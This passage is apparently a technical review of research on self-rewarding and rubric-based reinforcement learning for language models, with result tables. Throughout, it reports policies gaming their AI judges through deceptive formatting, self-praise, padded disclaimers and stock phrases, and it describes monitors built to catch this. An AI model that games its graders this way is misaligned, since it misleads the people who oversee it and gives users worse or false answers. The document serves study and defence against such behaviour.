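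Wilson and colleagues' full training runs, on Qwen3-4B-Base, lasted only 20 steps. In the run trained with voting, the gap between the voting reward and true accuracy grew from 9 points to 15. In a run trained with an answer key, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points. The voting run therefore showed reward drift, even though the model was improving. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with the key. The most common of 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training with voting and 84.5% after training with the key.

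These gains don't conflict with the later collapses. The model saw about 5,000 problems in 20 steps of 256, fewer than the 6,400 to 9,600 that Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen when it peaked, though the two experiments used different models and data.

### When checking is easier than solving

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) chose tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. In Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 can take several attempts, but checking that 7 × 3 − 2 works takes only a multiplication and a subtraction. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. To make cheating harder, they showed the judge only the text that the policy had marked as its answer, without any surrounding explanation. A program measured how often the policy's answers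 were actually correct.

The policy still learned to exploit three of the four judging prompts, with tricks such as deceptive formatting and misleading sums, and its reward climbed above its true success rate. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as it did when the program supplied the reward. But the researchers had revised that prompt several times to reduce false positives. On a task without a checking program, they would have struggled to tell the safe prompt from the other three.

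He and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to judge their own Countdown answers. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dropped as the policy began to exploit the judge, then recovered and settled above 50%. The true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with both judging prompts, while the base version worked with only one.

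Simonds and colleagues next tried integration, where answers are easy to check by differentiating them. On simple integrals, the frozen judge wrongly accepted about 10% of answers and wrongly rejected about 10%. Its false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but the policy kept improving. They then had the model write 9,000 practice problems based on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, and judge its own solutions. It reached 43% on the exam, an 8% improvement on the untrained model, and then stopped improving. GPT-4o scored 42%, a difference of less than one question on the 20-question exam.

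In a further run with GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger reasoning model rose from 50% to 67% on the exam, well above GPT-4o's own score. This is better evidence that a judge needn't be good at the task. For this to work, the judge has to have an easier job than the policy. The self-judging agent in DRACO also had an easier job, because it could read the apps' responses to each step. Zhou's judge, by contrast, had to work through the same sums as the policy, with a plausible wrong answer already in front of it. Reading the story about the two sisters is quicker than writing it, but there is no short calculation that can check whether it is good.

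### Self-rewards with rubrics

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested self-judging on open-ended questions about medicine and science. A frozen copy of the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, judged whether each answer met the criteria in a supplied rubric. The method then divided the reward among the answer's tokens, giving more to tokens that had more influence on the verdict. It measured each token's influence by multiplying the gradient of the verdict's log-probability by the token's embedding.

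The untrained policy scored 32.2 on HealthBench. Replacing the frozen copy with larger judges made little difference to the trained policy:

| Judge during training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RaR-Medicine | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the policy, 1.5B | 44.5 | 55.0 | 35.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 45.3 | 55.6 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.7 | 56.8 | 34.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 45.9 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 43.5 |

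The rubrics may explain much of this. They contain knowledge from physicians, survey articles or reference answers, so the small judge often only has to check whether the answer includes a fact stated in the rubric. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters graded these tests, and the HealthBench score also rose, from 28.1 to 36.4, when a Mistral model graded it. Both graders used the same kind of rubric as the training, so they could catch a false verdict by the small judge but not a policy that met the criteria while giving poor advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that failure on medical prompts.

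GPQA-Diamond, the only test with an answer key, is uninformative because the trained model scored 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. Zhang and colleagues also print an answer about malaria pills as an example of high factual accuracy. The answer says that chloroquine does not work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two main malaria parasites, but later says that it works against most strains of malaria.

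A policy can also write the rubric itself. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write a list of criteria before each answer. A separate model with fixed weights, trained to apply rubrics, then checked the answer against that list and against a "golden" rubric from the training data. Yu and colleagues also tried each rubric without the other. The runs reached their best results after about 90 steps:

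| Rubric used for the reward | IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Accuracy of a judge using the policy's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 61.0 | 19.1 | 79.6 | 71.7 |
| Golden only | 64.9 | 23.1 | 82.4 | 74.6 |
| Policy's own only | 64.7 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Both | 65.6 | 24.8 | 83.2 | 73.6 |

Programs can check whether answers follow the instructions in IFEval and IFBench, so the gains without the golden rubric are real. But the policy's rubrics got worse, since another model judged answers less accurately with them than with the rubrics from before reinforcement learning. Training with the golden rubric improved the policy's rubrics. The policy trained without the golden rubric also scored 43.0 on EvalAgent, which tests open-ended answers against expert criteria, compared with 47.8 for golden-only training.

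A policy can satisfy its own rubric by making the rubric easy. Yu and colleagues expected this and added a bonus for rubrics with about ten criteria. Without the bonus, the average number of criteria on EvalAgent fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the score dropped from 50.1 to 45.6, even though the golden rubric was still part of the reward. They argue that the own-rubric reward works because answers follow the policy's criteria more closely. That explanation looks incomplete, because training with only the golden rubric improved this consistency almost as much.

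### Freezing the judge or updating it

In majority voting, the votes come from the current policy, so the standard changes with every update. Shafayat and colleagues instead collected votes once from the model before training, then trained it against those stored answers. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary voting. With stored answers, the policy can't earn rewards by collapsing to the same answer for every question. If the stored answer to the rectangle problem is 144, a policy that always answers 7 gets no reward on that problem.

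However, Wilson and colleagues found that stored votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the correct update. The two findings are compatible if training on stored votes is slower and steadier.

Freezing the judge gives less protection when the reward is a written verdict. The three judges that the Countdown policy exploited were all frozen, and a frozen judge keeps the same blind spots throughout training. Simonds and colleagues attribute the plateau on the Integration Bee to the frozen judge and suggest updating it along with the policy, but they did not try this. Yuan and colleagues updated theirs, but only for two rounds. Zhu and colleagues' safety experiment is still the most direct comparison of the two designs. In that experiment, the updated judge did much more harm than the frozen one when many of the initial labels were wrong.

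An updated judge needs some outside evidence to correct it. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may otherwise adapt to each other while independently measured performance stagnates or declines. Kimi K2's checkable tasks are meant to supply that evidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a reward equal to the probability the current model assigns to its own answer. That is closer to the confidence rewards that He and colleagues tested than to the scores of a judge applying a rubric, so the theory doesn't settle whether such a judge can do without outside evidence.

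### What the independent measures can show

Many of these experiments measured whether the finished model was better, which is a different matter from whether its reward stayed accurate during training. The table separates the two:

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Independent measure | Did the reward stay tied to quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Current model's written scores | GPT-4's preferences; human rankings of human answers | Unknown for the model's own answers |
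| Pan and colleagues | Same model's scores, no training | Human readers | No for GPT-3.5; more closely for GPT-4 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Current model's votes | Answer keys | Until about step 400–600 |
| He and colleagues, DAPO | Votes or confidence | Answer keys | Up to about 1,000 steps at best |
| Wilson and colleagues | Current model's votes | Answer keys | The gap grew within 20 steps, but accuracy rose |
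| Simonds and colleagues, Countdown | Frozen copy's verdicts | A program | With one prompt out of four |
| He and colleagues, Countdown | Model's own verdicts | A program | Partly, after a dip near step 200 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Frozen copy with supplied rubrics | Two AI graders, also using rubrics | Unknown |
| Yu and colleagues, own rubric only | Own rubric, separate verifier | Programs, for two of the tests | Rubrics got worse, but instruction following improved |

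The entries are "unknown" because neither Yuan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tracked the self-judge's scores against human opinions of the same answers, so a growing gap could have gone unnoticed. The gains may still be real, and Yuan and colleagues' final model may well give better answers than the one they started with.

Checking answers against a key can show that accuracy rose, but not that the reward caused the rise. Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the model improved on two sets of competition problems even though nearly all the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong. Random rewards also improved DRACO's agent. To attribute an improvement to a self-reward, researchers therefore need to show that it works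 better than a random reward in the same setup.

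## Rubric training with a separate AI judge

In most of the self-judging experiments, an answer key or a program could check the rewards. Medical advice and explanations of research rarely have either. For these tasks, developers often train the policy with a separate, inexpensive AI judge and a rubric, and use stronger AI judges only to evaluate the trained policy.

Training with a separate AI judge can go wrong in two ways. The judge may misapply the rubric and give credit for something the answer doesn't contain, or the rubric itself may omit something important, such as whether the rest of the answer is true. A better judge misapplies criteria less often but can't supply missing ones. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, designed their experiments to separate these causes. They had stronger judges grade the same answers under the same rubric to find misapplied criteria.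 To find omissions, they had the stronger judges compare answers, first using the rubric and then without it.

### The same rubric under a weak and a strong judge

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, once for each pairing of a prompt set (12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts) with a judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). Every prompt had its own rubric, and all other settings were the same across runs. They compared the judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in each domain.

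Every 25 training steps, the experimenters graded answers to 300 test prompts in each domain and looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes the current answer on it but failed the answer from 25 steps earlier. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

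Suppose GPT-4o-mini newly credits an answer to the bicarbonate question with giving the right dose (weight 5) and explaining the lab values (weight 2). If all three panel members find that the answer doesn't give the right dose, the exploitation rate is 5/7, or 71%.

| Domain | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
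| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was false. It can also rise because the policy has already learned the criteria it can meet, which leaves false credits as a larger share of the new ones. Still, the panel judged that most of what GPT-4o-mini newly rewarded late in training was missing from the answers. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates on medical prompts also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

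The panel consists of AI models, so its verdicts are not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on passes and on fails and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored within the same range, with 80.2 on medicine and 80.1 on science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the "exploitation" that remained under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The answers the experts graded came from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't measure the panel's accuracy on answers that a policy had learned to write for a judge.

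HealthBench provides a further check because it uses physician-written rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. The weak-judge policy followed the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models, although its fall was small and it stayed well above its starting point. Each setup had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

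### How answers got credit they hadn't earned

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit but the whole panel refused it. They had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence why each mistake happened, without mentioning the topic, and then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. If the criterion requires the right dose and a warning about correcting too fast, the judge might accept the dose alone. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. An answer that recommends "correcting the acidosis gradually" might get credit for the 150 mEq that a careful doctor would presumably give. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched the criterion too loosely, for example by accepting any discussion of bicarbonate dosing in place of the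 specific dose.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited weaknesses present from the start, as Wang's policies did on grade-school maths. Clearer instructions may not be enough to remove these weaknesses, because the grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing.

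### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three of the most capable models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how probable those answers were with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is

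Δ = average of [ℓ(answer, given the prompt) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and rubric)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without help, the answers it would write if it could see the rubric.

The policy's own rubric-guided answers make a useful target because it was already good at following a rubric it could see. On medical prompts, the untrained model earned 75% of the panel's points with the rubric in view and 25% without it. Reinforcement learning under the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. A policy therefore moves toward its rubric-guided answers if it learns to include what the rubric requires, but may not if it learns to mislead the judge.

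In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end. But the practical benefit was small. Across three policy sizes on medical prompts, stopping where the gap peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the highest training reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The gap also can't be used to detect what the rubric omits, because the rubric defines the target.

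### When the rubric leaves out what matters

To look for omissions, the researchers compared the untrained model with the final policy from the medical run under the strong judge. Judges from the reference panel saw both answers to 500 prompts. When they had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they did not, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

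| Quality | Untrained model | After training with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Overall scores fell in every run, as rated by GPT-5.4 or the panel, but they fell less with the stronger judge. On medical prompts, the score fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. On science prompts, it fell by 1.65 points with the weaker judge and 0.31 with the stronger one. Even in the run with the 0.31-point drop, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

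A possible reason is that criteria rewarding an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria requiring the answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

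Longer answers also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed as the policy satisfied more of the content criteria. The number of errors matters for the drop in factual correctness because the judges were instructed to tie those ratings to it. They were also instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. Conciseness and relevance were two of the five qualities they rated before giving an overall score, so the "rubric-free" judges did have a short, general rubric, which favored brevity. A patient might reasonably prefer the fuller answer, but probably not if it contained more false statements.

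On HealthBench prompts, where more of the rubric weight goes to correctness and avoiding errors, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, but it fell even though the policy's HealthBench score rose. A higher score on a benchmark with carefully written rubrics is not enough to show that answers got better overall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reached a similar conclusion using separate physician-written criteria, so the result depends less on how Mahmoud and colleagues worded their instructions. They did not test whether adding negative criteria would have prevented the loss, and the evidence that rubric content explains it is correlational.

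### Giving a judge a known bias

In ordinary training, several faults in a judge can act at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit any of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a fault on purpose. They model a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

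and define hacking as a rise in the average bias while true quality stays flat or falls. Since true quality is unobservable, they used the score of an ordinary AI judge in its place, and called this the clean score. A second judge detected one chosen shortcut, and the reward was

reward = clean score + α·*b*

where *b* is 1 if the answer contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments.

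The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges used Qwen3.5-27B. The experimenters tried four shortcuts on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. They dated its onset to the first step at which the reward had clearly separated from the clean score and the shortcut had become common among top-scoring answers:

| Task | Rewarded shortcut | Onset of hacking | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
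|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words, such as "feel free" | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words, such as "empower" | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Praise for the answer itself | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Praise for the answer itself | Step 478 | 0.53 |

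The odds ratio compares how often the shortcut appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in the successful ones. The policy took longer to adopt shortcuts with low ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a phrase along with the good answers that contain it, whereas the low scores of bad answers slow the spread of a phrase found mostly in them. With six runs, this is only a plausible pattern, and how often the policy initially used each shortcut may matter as much. The researchers suspect that no hacking appeared in two combinations because the shortcuts were rare at the start.

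Once the policy had found a shortcut, its use of that shortcut usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Use of the three-part format rose more slowly. When the experimenters asked the untrained model to use each shortcut, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, so the format was probably harder to produce reliably.

Self-praise was the last shortcut to appear and did the most harm. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The corresponding IFBench scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. A developer who had stopped at step 400 would have seen no sign of the problem. Kimi K2's rule against answers that argue for their own quality is meant to prevent this habit. Two of the three hacked HealthBench policies still scored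 slightly higher than the model before training.

A bonus of 0.5 is large, since the researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as success on the task. A natural bias of that size would be easier to notice than most. The onsets came in a similar order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The clean judge may also have had its own biases, which the experiment couldn't detect.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the onset from training logs, without seeing the clean scores or being told what the shortcut was. Their best agent came within 16 steps on five of the six runs. On the sixth, the slow-spreading format, it was 82 steps late. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, and then searched the steps in between. A simpler monitor that looked at sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six cases. A habit of adding plausible but false medical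 details would be much harder to find this way than a repeated word or closing phrase, which is easy to count.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Several groups have tried to prevent hacking without adding any checkable outcome. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of the rubric at each training step, always leaving at least three criteria. The same remaining criteria apply to all the answers in a group, so the scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

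The idea is that a trick which satisfies one criterion will no longer earn a reward every time. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gets 2 points from each of three criteria. If every criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both leads average 3 points. But the first is always either 6 or 0, while the second is usually 2 or 4. In general, if *u* is an answer's lead under the full rubric and *f* the share of criteria removed, then

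average lead = (1 − *f*)·*u*

variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) · sum of *w*²δ²

where *w* is a criterion's weight and δ is the difference between the answer's verdict on that criterion and the group's average verdict.

Dropout therefore doesn't reduce a trick's average advantage over other ways of earning points, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It makes the reward for the trick noisier, which may slow its spread. It also adds noise to the reward for an answer that scores highest because it alone has the right bicarbonate dose. Yang and colleagues treat this mathematics as motivation and don't claim it explains their results.

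They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy on two benchmarks outside the training data: HealthBench-Hard, the most difficult part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions. In the table, "overclaimed" means the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude failed. The figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the late scores average steps 400 to 600:

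| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard, best | Late | Overclaimed | ResearchQA, best | Late | Overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Without dropout, Claude's HealthBench-Hard score peaked around step 240 and then fell while GPT-4o-mini's continued to rise. With dropout, the peaks were about as high and the later decline was smaller. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with dropout of half the criteria, so most of the decline remained. A run without dropout, stopped at its peak, would have scored about ten points higher than the late average with dropout. But a developer would need a stronger judge or another signal, such as the self-internalization gap,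 to identify the peak.

The medical gains may be largely chance. The biggest was 3.0 points, from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2% with half the criteria removed and 23.2% with none removed. A second training run with half removed scored 23.1%. Almost all the other configurations had a single run, so gains of one or two points mean little. The gains of 6 and 7 points on ResearchQA are more convincing, although they also come from single runs.

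Removing too much of the rubric didn't help. With about 60% of the criteria gone, the larger model scored 27.7% on HealthBench-Hard late in training. A method that instead gave more weight to criteria on which the answers differed scored 27.0%. These differences are also small.

Many rubrics state one requirement several times in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons. The largest gain was measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs just described.

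Dropout can make a judge's errors harder to exploit, but it can't make up for criteria the rubric omits, because the remaining criteria come from the original list. Claude also graded with the benchmarks' rubrics, so the experiment wouldn't have detected the loss of overall quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for omissions in advance. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone. Another copy of the model then tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the rubric for a question about France only requires the answer to name Paris as the capital, the second copy can write that Paris is the capital and lies in Asia.

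An attack succeeds if the training judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the answer has a serious flaw. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

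The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers with known preferences. Rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the preferred answer a higher score in 70.1% of pairs, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics' accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing a bad answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote an answer without trying to make it bad. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.4 to 4.7.

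The improvement was largest on questions that have right answers. Accuracy rose by 12 to 13 points on the knowledge, reasoning and maths sets of JudgeBench, which contains pairs where one answer is objectively correct. It rose by about 4 points on two sets of chat questions. One reason may be that the repair model has to state the facts needed to judge each criterion, so for a maths problem it can write the solution into the rubric. For the story about the two sisters, the attacker could write a dull version in which they have distinct voices and the ending follows from earlier events. The quality judge would then have to recognize that it is dull, and the repair model would have to turn that judgment into a criterion.

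Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did better. Using 2,000 prompts from real conversations, the researchers trained three small Qwen models with each of several kinds of rubric. The repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, rose from 28.9% to 30.2% with directly written rubrics and to 33.6% with repaired ones. Its average score on HealthBench-Hard, whose criteria were not used in training, rose from 28.9 to 29.6 and 32.2, respectively.

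These results show better policies but give little evidence about drift, because the researchers didn't compare the reward with an independent score throughout training. The length correction makes it less likely that the policy won by padding its answers. But GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training verdicts, so the two may share biases. A rubric that survives the process may still be exploitable, because the attacker gets at most seven rounds on each prompt, while a policy in training can apply a trick learned on one prompt to thousands of others. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that mistakes by the quality judge can end up in the rubric.

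### Writing penalties during training

Fixes made before training can't address habits that the policy develops later. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues therefore add criteria during training. Their main reward comes from a preference model trained on human comparisons, not from a rubric judge, so the results are indirect evidence about rubric rewards, although the method could be used with either kind of reward.

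Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It looks for a dubious habit that the preference model seems to reward and can add one penalty to a running list. A smaller judge checks every rollout against the list, and the reward becomes

reward = preference score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled answer triggers it. The penalties resemble Kimi K2's rules against flattery and self-justification, but a model writes these penalties during the run in response to the policy's behavior.

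The policy, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps on one of two tasks, writing a counselor's next reply to a patient or writing a short story. Two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counseling and EQ-Bench for stories, measured the results:

| Training reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
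| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the preference model was the only reward, its score kept rising while both benchmark scores fell. Adding the penalties raised the peak benchmark scores and made the later declines smaller. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded MindEval in these results, which could have favored the method. But when Kimi K3 graded MindEval instead, the final score was still higher with the penalties (4.06) than without them (3.54).

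The habits were easy to see once someone looked. Without penalties, about 60% of counseling replies started with "Okay", up from almost none. Nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, so the story about the two sisters would probably have contained it too. Some habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the preference model never scored. When the policy wrote stories, the share of its reasoning texts that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

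The list eventually held penalties for 20 counseling habits. Without the penalties, the final policy averaged more than four of these habits per reply, compared with fewer than two with them. The rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates. The method can't penalize a habit until it appears in several answers, and "Okay" spread as quickly as before until a penalty covered it. The penalty writer must also recognize the habit as a fault, which is easier with repeated openings than with a false medical claim that sounds right.

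Baldo and colleagues used their list of the policy's tricks to retrain the preference model, trying to remove the underlying fault. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. Each new pair had two replies to the same prompt, a high-scoring one that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new policy against the retrained model. Its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and it developed mostly different tricks. The old and new preference models were 78.5% and 78.6% accurate on a fixed test set, so that test did not show how easily a policy could exploit either of them. The experiment is only weak evidence about continual retraining on checked results, as in Kimi K2, because it covered a single round of retraining on faults that another AI model had identified.

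## Joining checkable outcomes to the rubric score

Hidden criteria, repaired rubrics and running penalties can all be used without an answer key. When part of a task has a checkable outcome, a developer can include the result in the reward, as Moonshot seems to have done with K2.5. The formula for combining that result with the rubric score determines how much good presentation can make up for a wrong answer.

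### Adding and multiplying

Take four answers to the rectangle problem, of which only one reaches 144. A program gives each answer 1 or 0 for correctness, and a judge gives it a quality score between 0 and 1. The developer can average the two numbers or multiply them:

| Answer | Quality | Average | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144, terse | 0.4 | 0.70 | +1.41 | 0.40 | +1.73 |
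| 150, polished | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.47 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 140, untidy | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 128, untidy | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.03 | 0 | −0.58 |

Averaging the two scores puts the polished wrong answer above the group's mean, so GRPO makes it more probable. Equal weights still prevent a wrong answer from outscoring a right one, since a wrong answer can score at most 0.5 and a right one scores at least that much. If quality had a weight of 0.7, the polished wrong answer would score 0.63 and beat the terse right one, at 0.58.

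With the product, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 however well it reads, and the judge's score only ranks right answers against each other. The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, which is more likely on harder problems. If the terse answer had also been wrong, all four products would be 0. The average would still rank the answers, and the polished 150 would get an advantage of +1.62. That helps if the quality score measures progress toward a solution, but if it measures how convincing the text is, the policy learns to write convincing wrong answers, as Zhou's did.

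### An average with a veto

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, used an average to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about images, such as charts and geometry diagrams. Gemini 3 Pro saw the image and a reference answer and wrote about seven criteria per question. The reward was

reward = 0.5 × (final answer correct) + 0.5 × (weighted share of positive criteria met)

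If the judge confirmed that an answer fell into one of the rubric's pitfalls, the answer lost both halves of its reward. Like multiplying the two scores, this veto can remove the whole reward, but it depends on the judge's opinion rather than on the checked answer.

Groups with no right answer must have been common, at least early in training. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had failed all eight trial attempts on 36% of the 50,248 training questions. A pure product would have given little or no signal on those questions, while the average let the rubric guide the policy.

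Training on the final answer alone gave an average of 66.25 across four general and academic scores. Adding the rubric raised the average to 67.74, and computing a separate advantage for each criterion raised it to 68.04. Across seven scores for visual maths, charts and logic, the average was 61.94 with answer-only training and 62.45 with the rubric and separate advantages. Answer-only training still scored higher on three of the tests. Tian and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may have omitted or misweighted what those tests measure.

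These runs show the effect of adding a rubric to a correctness check. No run used the rubric alone, so they can't show the effect of adding the check to a rubric. The answer-only run used batches of 480 questions and the rubric runs used batches of 192, so the number and size of the updates also differed, which weakens the comparison. An AI model, rather than a program, scored correctness by comparing the final answer with the reference, which is much easier than judging an answer without one.

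### Multiplying quality by usefulness

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, come closer to isolating the effect of grounding. Their policy writes a plan for solving a programming or maths problem. A second model with fixed weights, called the executor, turns the plan into a program or an answer, which a program then checks. A reward model scores the plan's quality from 0 to 1. It learned to do this from 6,000 groups of plans, each with one good plan and several versions that a language model had deliberately damaged. The reward is

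reward = 0.5 × (check result) + 0.5 × quality × uplift

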